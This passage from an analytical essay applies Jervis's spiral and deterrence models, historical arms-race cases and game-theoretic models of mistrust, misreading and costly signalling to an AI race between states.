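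Advanced AI looks like a hard case on both counts. A model that can find flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them, and a foreign observer who counts the chips in a data centre can't tell which the owner intends. People who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage believe, in effect, that attack is stronger than defence. AI belongs in the most dangerous part of the table if they are right, but not if James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser.

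### Two models with opposite advice

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes two ways a government can bring on the conflict it wants to avoid. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* condense the relevant chapter.

The spiral model starts with two states, A and B, with only minor differences. A arms or makes a threat, expecting this to make B behave better. B becomes frightened or angry and arms too. A knows that it meant no harm and assumes that B knows this as well, so it can only explain B's response as hostility. A decides that its first measure was too mild and adds another, and B responds in the same way. A's mistake is believing that punishment will produce compliance, and the remedy is conciliation.

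In the deterrence model, B is an aggressor. A makes a concession, mistakenly expecting it to satisfy B. B concludes that threats work and makes a larger demand. When A decides to stand firm, B wrongly assumes that A's warnings are a bluff, goes too far and starts a war that neither side planned at that moment. The model's remedy is for A to be firm from the beginning.

Suppose B announces a huge programme of AI data centres six months after A announced one. In the spiral model, B is reacting to A, and A should offer reassurance and perhaps slow down. In the deterrence model, B is testing whether A will let itself be overtaken, and A should build faster. The announcement fits both models equally well. Choosing the wrong response does harm, because firmness further alarms a frightened rival and a concession encourages an aggressive one.

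People who disagree over such a case often accuse each other of naivety or warmongering. Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988) argues that they are really disagreeing about a fact, namely what the other state wants. They could accept the same theory of international politics and still give opposite advice. A rival's assurances can't settle the question, for the reason given in the previous section, but governments have been tempted to ask anyway. British officials discussed asking Hitler what he wanted, and the Americans did ask Stalin. In the 1870s, Disraeli's cabinet greatly exaggerated Russia's ambitions. Jervis cites a historian's view that even its most suspicious members would have relaxed if they could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the tsar had known they were reading the telegrams, he could have written them to reassure the cabinet.

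The MIT notes add some questions that may help when the answer is unclear. One is whether an aggressive state sees itself as aggressive. A state that does will assume that others know it too and will take a concession as weakness, while a state that has convinced itself that it was wronged may see the same concession as justice. Another is whether the concession would make the rival stronger in the next dispute. Territory often does, and advanced chips would too, so even a rival with modest aims today might want more once it had the chips.

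### Where the mistaken beliefs come from

Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) lists fourteen hypotheses about how leaders misread other states. The most basic is that people fit new information into what they already believe. Jervis cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with reversed suit colours than ordinary cards, and sometimes mistook the reversed cards for ordinary ones. Evidence about a foreign government is far less clear than a playing card, so expectations have more influence on how leaders interpret it. The American secretary of state John Foster Dulles, for example, saw a threatening motive behind Khrushchev's arms cuts in the mid-1950s.

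Holding on to a belief against some of the evidence isn't always irrational. Scientists would make no progress if they dropped a theory at every odd reading. But in 1795 the astronomer Lalande saw Neptune, took it for a star, and noticed that it had apparently moved. He decided that this was unreasonable and crossed out his first observation. Jervis claims that people err more often by clinging to a view too long than by changing it too soon. A rival that wants to show its good faith therefore has to do something that is hard to reconcile with the old belief.

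Leaders also see the other side as more united and deliberate than it is. They know about the quarrels, delays and misunderstood orders in their own government, but they see only what the other government finally does. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively towards each other while their governments were trying to settle their dispute over the islands. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Both therefore thought they were being friendly and getting hostility in return.

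Perhaps the most damaging habit is failing to see that one's own acts look threatening. When the US Senate considered the treaty that created NATO in 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a state planning aggression had reason to fear it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed and cited the proverb about the guilty who flee when nobody is pursuing them. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. A year later, as American troops advanced through Korea towards the Chinese border, Acheson thought China would not intervene because it understood that the United States was no threat to it. China did intervene, and American leaders attributed this to unremitting Chinese hostility.

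These habits mostly push in the same direction, and Jervis thinks governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. He also points out that correcting for this might not serve a government's interests. Suppose a needless arms race would do 10 units of harm and trusting an aggressor would do 100. Suspicion then does less expected harm whenever the chance that the rival is aggressive is above one in eleven. But the figure of 10 may be too low. If the arms race can itself end in war, or in a catastrophe with AI that nobody controls, suspicion may do as much harm as misplaced trust.

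### Britain and Germany before 1914

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior fleet would let Germany land its army and conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring the British any closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was a weapon against Britain, but argues that the British often forgot that their own navy already held Germany's colonies and overseas trade hostage.

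In 1907 the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe wrote a long memorandum arguing that Germany threatened British security and should be contained. Thomas Sanderson, formerly the office's most senior official, wrote a rebuttal. He suggested that to foreigners who read the British press, the empire must look like a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that made it scream whenever anybody came near. According to Jervis, few other Englishmen could be persuaded that their country might look like that. Britain contained Germany, the naval race continued, and in 1914 the two countries went to war.

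Historians still disagree about what Germany wanted, and therefore about whether British policy rested on a mistake. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had sought world power and had been willing to start a war to get it. Critics such as Gerhard Ritter argued that a frightened government had gambled to save its only reliable ally, Austria-Hungary, and miscalculated. More recently, Christopher Clark argued in *The Sleepwalkers* that several governments shared responsibility for the war.

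Jervis finds the choice between aggression and fear partly misleading. German leaders believed that attack had the advantage, so war looked like the best way both to expand and to avoid decline. Some of the evidence therefore fits both sides of the debate.

Crowe had also argued that Britain didn't need to settle whether Germany was planning for dominance or blundering towards it, because either would be equally dangerous to Britain. In his 1988 article, Jervis partly agrees, since Britain could not safely have let Germany win another European war, whatever Germany's aims were. He does think the war came from misperception in one sense, because the leaders would probably have made concessions if they had known that they faced four years of slaughter. That error was about P, the payoff from open conflict, and had little to do with beliefs about the other side's intentions.

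### Hitler and the appeasers

By the 1930s many British leaders believed that the First World War had grown out of misunderstandings and that patient diplomacy could have prevented it. They therefore worried about provoking Germany, which they thought only wanted its grievances put right. They applied the spiral model sensibly, but it didn't fit Hitler's government. He wanted far more than to correct the 1919 peace settlement, and concessions made him stronger without satisfying him.

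The evidence about Hitler's aims was ambiguous for longer than it now seems. Jervis notes that Hitler's actions fitted both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite the German people as long as he demanded only areas where Germans lived. In March 1939 he took over the Czech lands, which only unlimited ambition could explain, and most of the appeasers changed their minds. Jervis wonders what would have happened if Hitler had left Czechoslovakia alone for a while and made his demands on Poland first; the British might have gone on misreading him.

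Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but he doesn't seem to have been more open to evidence than Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong. In Jervis's account, both men fitted each new event into what they already thought. The same habit would have misled Churchill if Germany had been acting out of fear. This makes it harder to choose between today's analysts by how carefully they reason.

The 1939 crisis also followed the later steps of the deterrence model, because Hitler doubted that summer that Britain would fight. But the case gives less support to the model's remedy, firmness, than people usually suppose. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought earlier and on better terms, but they would still have had to fight, because both sides preferred war to the concessions that peace would have required. The opponents of appeasement understood Hitler's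 aims but wrongly thought that firmness alone would stop him.

### The German atomic bomb

The Allies knew that Nazi Germany wanted to win the war, but their fear of a German atomic bomb rested on a mistake about what Germany was doing. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Refugee scientists who knew them warned the British and American governments, and fear of coming second helped persuade both to begin work on a bomb. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. Germany never built the industrial plants that a bomb required, and in the spring of 1945 its physicists were still trying to get a reactor to run.

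An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was a long way from having one. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb, continued anyway. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered, and American aircraft dropped two more on Japan in August.

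The discovery in Strasbourg was a rare chance to see whether a country was acting out of fear or wanted to be ahead, and the American government continued with little hesitation. Part of the reason is that the bomb now had other purposes. In September 1944, two months before the discovery, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use it against Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in early 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The project had also cost well over a billion dollars, and officials who had spent that much in secret had reasons to want a result.

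Rotblat had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left at the end of 1944, when he learned there wouldn't be one. Very few of his colleagues did the same. He recalled that some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. So people on the same project had been playing different games. For Rotblat it was a stag hunt, and he stopped once he knew the other side had. For the government, which was at war and would have welcomed a bomb that its enemies lacked, T was probably above R all along. Fear of Germany had made both of them race, which hid the difference in their payoffs.

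### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign a convention that banned such weapons but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which prepared plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. American officials were suspicious, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

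Anyone in the West who took the Soviet signature as evidence of restraint made the appeasers' mistake. The Soviet side may have been mistaken too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also cheating, and that he changed his mind only when he toured American sites at the end of 1991 and found nothing. If his account is typical, some of the people who ran the programme believed they were competing with an American programme that had ended twenty years earlier. But a defector has reasons to describe his past work as defensive, and the leaders who approved the programme may have wanted an advantage in any case.

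This case also shows a limit of one result from hypergame theory. The result is that a mistake can't keep one side racing year after year while the other holds back, but it applies only when players see each other's actions. The Soviet Union hid its actions, so the United States saw nothing unexpected to learn from. The United States also had little need to respond in kind, because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. In Jervis's terms, its S, the payoff from cooperating while the other side defects, was tolerable. A government that expected a rival's secret AI project to be decisive could not take the same risk.

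### Were arms races really action and reaction?

Both of Jervis's models assume that each side's behaviour depends heavily on what the other does. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) dispute this for nuclear weapons in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a study from the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue against the claim that American programmes drove the arms race and that American restraint would have ended it. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, on Soviet spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Critics had predicted that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences would make a Soviet build-up unnecessary, but the largest growth in Soviet offensive forces came afterwards. They make a similar point about the naval race before 1914. Britain reduced its shipbuilding programme in 1906 and again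 in 1907, and Germany increased its own both times.

The study's best evidence concerns another possible cause of the Soviet build-up. It cites 1995 research for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on a huge defence industry that needed steady production. If that is right, some Soviet weapons were built neither out of fear nor to gain supremacy. A rival like this behaves as though racing were its dominant action, even if none of its leaders has that preference. Neither threats nor reassurance will have much effect until someone confronts the industry.

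The broader conclusion is less secure. Trachtenberg and colleagues agree that the two sides' programmes interacted, and they describe one American programme after another as a response to Soviet expansion, which is half of an action-reaction cycle. They also credit Reagan's missile defence plan with helping to force the reforms that ended the Soviet Union, which would be a very large Soviet reaction. According to an official Pentagon history they quote, neither country built its forces only in direct response to the other, but the same history expresses equal scepticism about explanations based on inexorable Soviet designs. The former officials they interviewed all rejected the action-reaction account of current American programmes, but they were not a neutral sample, since many had been responsible for the policies in question.

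A side whose restraint goes unanswered also can't tell from that why the other side kept going, as country A found in the previous section's worked example. The British cuts were especially hard to interpret. Britain was building fewer battleships, but in 1906 it also launched HMS Dreadnought, which made every older battleship look obsolete. A German admiral could reasonably have seen the launch as an escalation.

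### Rivals who are both greedy and afraid

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, distinguishes whether a state is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than security, from whether it is insecure. Much of the argument over these cases assumes instead that a state is either an aggressor or a frightened defender. The spiral model describes a rival that is insecure but not greedy. The deterrence model describes one that is greedy but feels secure, because it knows the other side has no aggressive plans. Neither model covers a state that is both greedy and insecure, which Glaser regards as their most important omission.

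Imperial Germany is a plausible example. It wanted a larger place in the world, and it feared that Russia and France would soon be too strong for it. Glaser notes that proving Germany was expansionist, or even that it deliberately chose war, would not refute the spiral model. A critic would also have to show that insecurity didn't make Germany want the war.

Policy is harder when a rival is both greedy and fearful. In the payoffs used here, such a state ranks T above R and also fears S. Reassurance reduces only the fear, while threats can lower T but increase its fear. The remaining option is to make aggression unprofitable without threatening the rival's safety, usually by favouring defensive forces over offensive ones. This works best where the two are easy to tell apart, so it may be of limited use with AI.

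Glaser also questions the idea that a rival learns as a single mind would. A threat or concession may matter mostly because it strengthens one faction in the rival's government against another. Governments can also be bad at evaluating their own strategy, for example when armed services or political coalitions benefit from an exaggerated threat and nobody can check their claims. A clear signal of good intentions may then change nothing, because the people who interpret it have an interest in treating it as a trick.

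When a government can't tell what kind of rival it faces, Jervis recommends a policy that won't fail disastrously if its assumptions are wrong. He says the government should be firm and visibly ready to fight, but should also make promises and be really willing to consider the other side's interests. He admits that this is difficult and that neither officials nor scholars have fully worked out how to do it.

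### What selected cases can prove

The two world wars are poor tests of the models because they inspired the models. Jervis calls the deterrence model the World War II model and the spiral model the World War I model, but says that neither war fits its model exactly. A fairer test would use cases chosen without knowing how they ended, including rivals who stayed at peace, whom scholars study much less. Jervis suspects that peaceful relations depend more on routine and constraint than on accurate perception. If so, many governments may have misread each other badly without going to war, and a list of wars that began with misperceptions would make misperception look more dangerous than it is.

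Rivals can escalate because their aims conflict, so escalation alone doesn't show that the spiral model applies. American and Japanese threats escalated through the 1930s until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and each side misread the other along the way. But Japan was willing to risk defeat to keep its hold on China, and the United States was willing to fight to stop it. The escalation mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Analysts of AI competition face the same problem when they cite a sequence of export controls and countermeasures as proof that the two governments have misunderstood each other.

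Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, separates the problem of identifying a misperception from that of showing that it helped to cause a war. Both are difficult. A leader who judged that a rival was probably aggressive wasn't necessarily wrong if the rival turned out to be peaceful, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 90 percent chance of rain. Being right doesn't show good judgement either. Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office saw early that Hitler would rearm as fast as he could, but explained only that he knew the Germans better than the military officials who disagreed with him. The appeasers' mistake is about as well established as any in diplomatic history, but it may have affected when the war came and on what terms without affecting whether it came.

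A single case can refute a general claim. The Manhattan Project shows that a race begun from fear can continue after the fear ends, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can sign a ban without preferring restraint. These cases can't show how often either happens, or which kind of rival the United States or China is now. Jervis estimated that governments exaggerate hostility more often than they overlook it, but he relied on a record that historians assembled largely by studying relationships that went wrong.

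## Models of mistrust: when a wrong belief lasts and when it is corrected

In the hypergame examples, each country was certain about what the other wanted, even when it was wrong. Governments are more often unsure. The main alternative to hypergames represents that doubt as a probability, so an analyst can work out how suspicious a government can be and still have reason to show restraint, and what evidence should change a suspicious government's mind.

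In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) started from players' beliefs about each other's beliefs, which can go on without end and which hypergame theory would later sort into levels. He put everything relevant about a player, both its payoffs and its beliefs, into a single label called its type. He then imagined a lottery that draws a type for each player before the game begins. Each player sees only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery. This one set of odds replaces the endless layers of belief, so the usual methods of game theory apply again.

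For an AI race we need only two types of player, one with the payoffs of a stag hunt and one with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Let q be the probability A assigns to B being the prisoner's-dilemma type. In the hypergame examples q was always 0 or 1, but now it can also be anything in between.

### How much suspicion restraint can survive

The comparison that the first section made for one set of stag-hunt payoffs also gives a general rule. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraining is worth pR + (1 − p)S on average and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraining is at least as good when

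p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A country loses P − S by showing restraint when its rival races, and gains R − T by showing restraint when its rival does too. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If R rises to 10 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 1/(7 + 1), or one eighth.

A prisoner's-dilemma type always races, so p can't be higher than 1 − q. If a stag-hunt rival would restrain, p is exactly 1 − q. A can then restrain with q as high as one half in the first case and seven eighths in the second. A can restrain despite much more suspicion in the second case because mutual restraint brings larger gains there.

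This works only if the rival sees the gains too. Suppose A thinks mutual restraint is worth 10, B thinks it is worth 4, and each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other is a prisoner's-dilemma type. That much suspicion is enough to make B race but not enough to make A race. If A knows that B values restraint at only 4, A races too, even though it values restraint at 10. If A assumes that B shares its view of the gains, A restrains alone and gets 1. When both sides see the larger gains, the effect can be stronger than the formula suggests, because a rival that used to prefer racing alone may now value mutual restraint (R) above racing alone (T), and so no longer be a prisoner's-dilemma type.

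Larger gains also don't sway a player that is certain its rival will race. When p is zero, restraining is worth S and racing is worth P, so R doesn't affect the choice. The threshold approaches zero as R grows but never reaches it. A better deal can therefore change such a government's choice only after something has made it less certain.

### What a reassuring signal has to cost

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how two stag-hunt types that distrust each other can find out that they are both stag-hunt types. He concluded that reassurance is possible if trustworthy players will take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In his model, two countries play two rounds. They choose at the same time in the first round, see what the other did, revise their beliefs and choose again. The first round's payoffs are the second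 round's multiplied by α, so if α is one half, the first round matters half as much as the second.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which are the numbers in our two tables minus 2. These let us work out what a signal must cost. Let t be each side's initial trust, meaning the probability it gives to the other being a stag-hunt type (so t is 1 − q). Suppose stag-hunt types restrain in the first round and prisoner's-dilemma types race, so that the first round reveals who is who. Neither type should want to switch:

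- A prisoner's-dilemma type that races at once expects 2αt, and then nothing, because the other side now knows what it is. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it expects αt − α(1 − t) in the first round and 2t in the second, when it betrays a partner that trusts it. Pretending doesn't pay if α is above 2t.
- A stag-hunt type that restrains expects 2αt − α(1 − t) in the first round and 2t in the second. If it races, it expects αt and then nothing. Restraining is worth the risk if α is below 2t/(1 − 2t), or at any stakes if t is at least one half.

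The stakes of a reassuring signal must therefore be high enough that a prisoner's-dilemma type won't copy it, but low enough that a stag-hunt type will risk it. If t is one third, the first round must matter at least two thirds as much as the second and at most twice as much. Some range always works, which is why Kydd argued that two security-seeking states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first, provided they start with something small enough. But the range shrinks quickly as t falls. If t is one tenth, the first round must be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second, and it is hard to imagine two governments setting the stakes of a first agreement that precisely.

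In a 2005 book, Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of steps to disengage from Europe, many of them unilateral, that an expansionist leader would not have taken, and in time even very suspicious Western observers changed their minds. The case fits the model well but is weaker as a test of it, because games of this kind often have several equilibria and a historian can usually find one that matches events.

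Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played it for money. As Kydd predicted, pairs of stag-hunt types cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, but they still cooperated much less than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being a stag-hunt type, stag-hunt pairs ended in needless conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes. Low initial trust was therefore a serious obstacle, though under Kydd's theory it need not be. The players also knew the payoffs and the exact odds, which no government does.

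### When one side misreads what the other did

Kydd's players see each other's first move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, examine what happens when they may not. They distinguish three problems:

- **Mistrust** is uncertainty about the other side's preferences or capabilities.
- **Misperception** is imperfect observation of what the other side did.
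- **Misunderstanding** is uncertainty about what the other side has seen, or about how much it trusts you.

They use "misperception" more narrowly than usual, to mean only a mistake about an action. Jervis and the hypergame theorists also use the word for a wrong belief about what a rival wants, which would come under mistrust here. To avoid confusion, we'll call a mistake about an action a misreading.

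In the main model, two countries take turns moving first. The first mover races or restrains, and the second gets a report of that choice before making its own. The report sometimes describes restraint as racing but never the reverse. Countries of the prisoner's-dilemma type always race, and a country's type never changes. The two countries begin equally suspicious of each other, and both know this. Each cares only about the current period, so neither will accept a loss now to teach the other something useful later.

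Suppose A and B are both stag-hunt types with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each starts with a 20 percent suspicion that the other is a prisoner's-dilemma type, and 5 percent of reports about restraint are wrong. If they take turns, the first mover will restrain as long as its suspicion is below about 65 percent. The limit is 50 percent when they move simultaneously, because each could then earn 3 by racing while the other restrains. A first mover that races always gets 2, because the second mover races in response. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that taking turns usually favours peace when misreadings are rare, contrary to the common idea that a first-mover advantage causes conflict.

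The consequences of a misreading depend on who knows about it. Suppose A shows restraint in year one, but B receives a report that A raced.

**Both sides know what the report said.** B's suspicion of A jumps from 20 to 83 percent. B races in year one and again in year two, when it moves first. But A knows about the false report and would expect any stag-hunt type to react this way, so it thinks no worse of B. In year three A moves first and restrains again. B has a 95 percent chance of seeing this correctly, and one correct report clears A completely, because a prisoner's-dilemma type would never restrain. If the report is wrong again, A can try again in year five. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two stag-hunt types in this situation eventually settle into mutual restraint with probability 1.

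**Only B knows what the report said.** B still races in year two, but now A doesn't know why. B may have misread A in year one, or A may be misreading B now. Both explanations are innocent but unlikely, so A's suspicion rises to 72 percent, which is over its limit, and it races in year three. B expected any country in A's position to race, whatever its type, so it learns nothing and its suspicion stays at 83 percent. Both countries then race in every later year, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a conflict trap.

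In the hypergame example, A turned hostile because it wrongly assumed that B had perfect information. Here A avoids that mistake and weighs the evidence correctly, but it still ends up with a false belief that nothing will ever correct.

The trap occurs only if misreadings are fairly rare. If 10 percent of reports were wrong, A would find the innocent explanations more plausible. Its suspicion would rise only to 57 percent, below the limit, which would now be 63 percent, and it would choose restraint in year three. More reliable reports make an accident less likely but more damaging, because the victim has less reason to think it was an accident.

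The trap also depends on neither country looking ahead. If A cared about later years, it might show restraint in year three as an experiment, accepting a small loss for a chance to change B's mind, as in the hypergame example. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that far-sighted leaders could break a trap this way, or with gestures that are hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who at the 1995 Rugby World Cup wore the jersey of a team that black South Africans associated with apartheid.

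For AI, the most doubtful assumption is probably that a country that is racing never appears to be showing restraint. The Soviet Union appeared to show restraint for years while it hid a biological weapons programme, and a government could also hide a large training run. If racing can be hidden, a single report of restraint can't prove that a country isn't racing, and cooperation would take longer to reach even in the public version of the model.

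**Each side remembers only the last thing it saw.** In the third version, misreadings are private again, but each government knows only the other side's most recent opening move, as if a new generation took office every year, and how long the two countries have been dealing with each other. With our numbers, a misreading in year one leads to racing in years two and three, as before. In year four, the government that moves first reasons that there have been three chances for an accident, so the present race is weaker evidence about the rival. Its suspicion is 64 percent, just under the limit, so it shows restraint and the two sides start afresh. Forgetting prevents permanent racing, but each new misreading starts another spell of it, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

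Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars from 1851 onwards, with periods of peace in between. The worst war began in 1948, and hard-line leaders negotiated the power-sharing agreement signed in 1957. The comparison illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because nobody measured what either party believed. The fresh starts in the model also come at exact times only because it assumes that everyone can count the years. Without that assumption, the cycles become irregular.

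Better information reduces racing only a little in this version. With our numbers, some racing occurs in about 9.7 percent of years. If the rate of misreadings falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, that share falls only to 7.2 percent, because a fresh start now comes every fourteen years instead of every three. Even if misreadings almost never happened, the share would stay above 6 percent. But if initial suspicion also falls by half, to 10 percent, racing occurs in only 3.4 percent of years. This is why Acemoglu and Wolitzky recommend reducing mistrust and misreadings together.

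Kydd had reached a more hopeful conclusion from a model in which the countries meet only once. In that model, needless conflicts between security-seeking states are a small share of all conflicts, and better information makes them even rarer. Each result depends on its model's assumptions. A long rivalry between the same two countries is closer to the repeated model, though it is harder to say whether the countries remember too much or too little, since officials change every few years but intelligence files remain.

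The comparison between public and private misreadings suggests a modest remedy, in which each side tells the other how it has interpreted the other's actions. This doesn't require either side to see more accurately. If A had learned in year one that B thought it was racing, they would have avoided the trap. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think that helping countries recognise each other's misreadings may be one of the most important things international organisations do. Mistrust itself may be harder for a mediator to resolve. In Sawada and Kijima's hypergame model, a mediator has the power to correct a wrong belief about preferences, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite work by Fey and Ramsay in which mediation fails when each side's private information is only about its own payoffs.

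### A rival that really does prefer to race

When both countries choose at once, mutual restraint is ruled out if either has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's deterrence model shows that this can change if the other country can see what that country does and respond. Suppose B has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, A has stag-hunt payoffs, both know this, and B moves first. If A always sees B's move correctly, B gets 2 by racing, because A will race in reply, and 3 by restraining, because A will then restrain too. B therefore restrains, even though it would prefer to race while A restrained.

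Misreadings weaken this deterrence but needn't destroy it. If A mistakes restraint for racing 5 percent of the time, B races a little under 5 percent of the time in equilibrium, and A responds to reports of racing slightly more than half the time. If the error rate doubles to 10 percent, B races about 9 percent of the time, because it has more to gain from racing when A knows that some reports against it would be false. In this model, being able to observe B's actions matters more than knowing its exact payoffs.

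The result depends on A being able to respond before B has secured its gain. That may be realistic for a slow build-up of data centres, but not if one training run could settle the competition before the other side could react.

### Signals from a country that expects to win

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts signalling models to a country that is about to take a decisive lead in AI, in this case the United States. A country shows restraint, in the paper's sense, if it gains an overwhelming advantage and doesn't use it to threaten another country's survival. It could still race as fast as possible to gain that advantage. If a rival believed a promise of such restraint, falling behind would be less frightening, so the promise would raise the rival's S. The rival might also be less tempted to start a war to stop the leader in time.

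In their model, the leading country is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gets its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that a signal might carry:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Can it make the promise credible? |
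|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the lead |
| Reducible | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | Yes, on the same condition |

The first two fail because an aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war. Peace gives it the chance to dominate its rival later, so it will make any concession a restrained leader would make. This is the reverse of Kydd's model, where an untrustworthy state reveals itself because it won't pass up an immediate gain. In the AI case the greatest gain comes last, and in Kydd's terms the second round may be so valuable that no concession a country could make today is large enough to serve as the first.

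Signals with the other two kinds of cost make exploitation unprofitable for both types of leader, so the rival no longer needs to know which type it faces. Unlike Kydd's signals, they don't reveal the leader's type in the basic model, because both types send them. An aggressive leader would reveal itself only if it preferred an early war to leaving its advantage unused. In the terms of the first section, these signals are a remedy for a country that really wants to race, because they change its payoffs.

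Finding a large enough penalty is difficult. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation. Patell and Guest therefore consider putting valuable assets in escrow. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They admit this would be far outside normal policy. A country made rich by AI might not mind losing the chips, or might take them back by force.

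Another problem is that governments change. Suppose there is a probability p that a restrained leader will have become aggressive by the time it has its advantage. If a preventive war would do the rival harm c and domination would do it harm V, waiting is better only if p is at most c/V. The rival can accept a 20 percent risk if domination would be five times as bad as war, but only a 2 percent risk if it would be fifty times as bad.

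Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about realistic cases because of the same arithmetic. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, and that the United States would abuse it. If the rival gives each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it puts the overall risk at one in eight. That is already below the 20 percent limit, so modest measures might be enough to keep it there. Patell and Guest's suggestions include giving Congress more control over the use of force and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Each measure is weak on its own, and some could backfire, since announcing new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince a rival that such weapons are close.

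### Do hypergames add anything?

Harsanyi's method can handle both certainty and doubt, and an analyst can translate any basic hypergame into its terms, so it is fair to ask why anyone needs hypergames. Sasaki and Kijima proved that the translation also preserves the predictions. The hyper Nash equilibria of the original are exactly the outcomes that the players' actual types can reach in an equilibrium of the translated game. The reverse translation isn't always possible, because a basic hypergame can't represent, for example, a government that sees a 30 percent chance that its rival prefers to race.

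However, the translation drops an assumption that most work in Harsanyi's tradition relies on, which is that players' beliefs are consistent. Harsanyi called beliefs consistent if they could all have come from one lottery whose odds everybody knows. Kydd's model and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's both make this assumption, but it fails in a translated hypergame. In the worked example, B wrongly believed that A preferred to race and gave the true situation no probability. No single lottery could produce both that belief and A's. Harsanyi's method still covers hypergames, because he extended his theory to inconsistent beliefs in a later part of the work, but most applied models leave that part out.

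Giving the truth zero probability matters most when a country could otherwise learn from experience. Suppose A restrains every year, and B thinks a country that is secretly racing would appear restrained in 10 percent of years. If B starts by giving a 1 percent chance to A being a stag-hunt type, that chance rises to 9 percent after one year of apparent restraint, 50 percent after two and 91 percent after three. If B starts at zero, the chance stays at zero, and B sees each year of restraint as another successful deception. If B also thinks such deception is impossible, then B has seen something it considered impossible, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, does not determine what B should believe next.

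The two approaches also differ over options that a player has never thought of. Harsanyi's method treats an option missing from a player's view as one that the player thinks its rival would never choose, because the payoff would be terrible. That describes the French in 1940 reasonably well, since they had dismissed an attack through the Ardennes, but it poorly describes a government surprised by a route to advanced AI that it had never imagined. Sasaki and Kijima point out that such a government would have to rebuild its picture of the game, and might well see the new option as attractive to its rival. But hypergame notation doesn't distinguish dismissed options from unimagined ones either, since it records only that the option is missing.

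When both governments in a rivalry have doubts, Harsanyi's approach works better because it can show how strong the doubts are and how evidence should change them. Hypergames are simpler to write down, and they suit a government that is certain or has overlooked something. Asking officials what their rival could do to change their minds is one way to find out which description fits. If they can't think of anything, a model in which they learn from evidence will be too optimistic.

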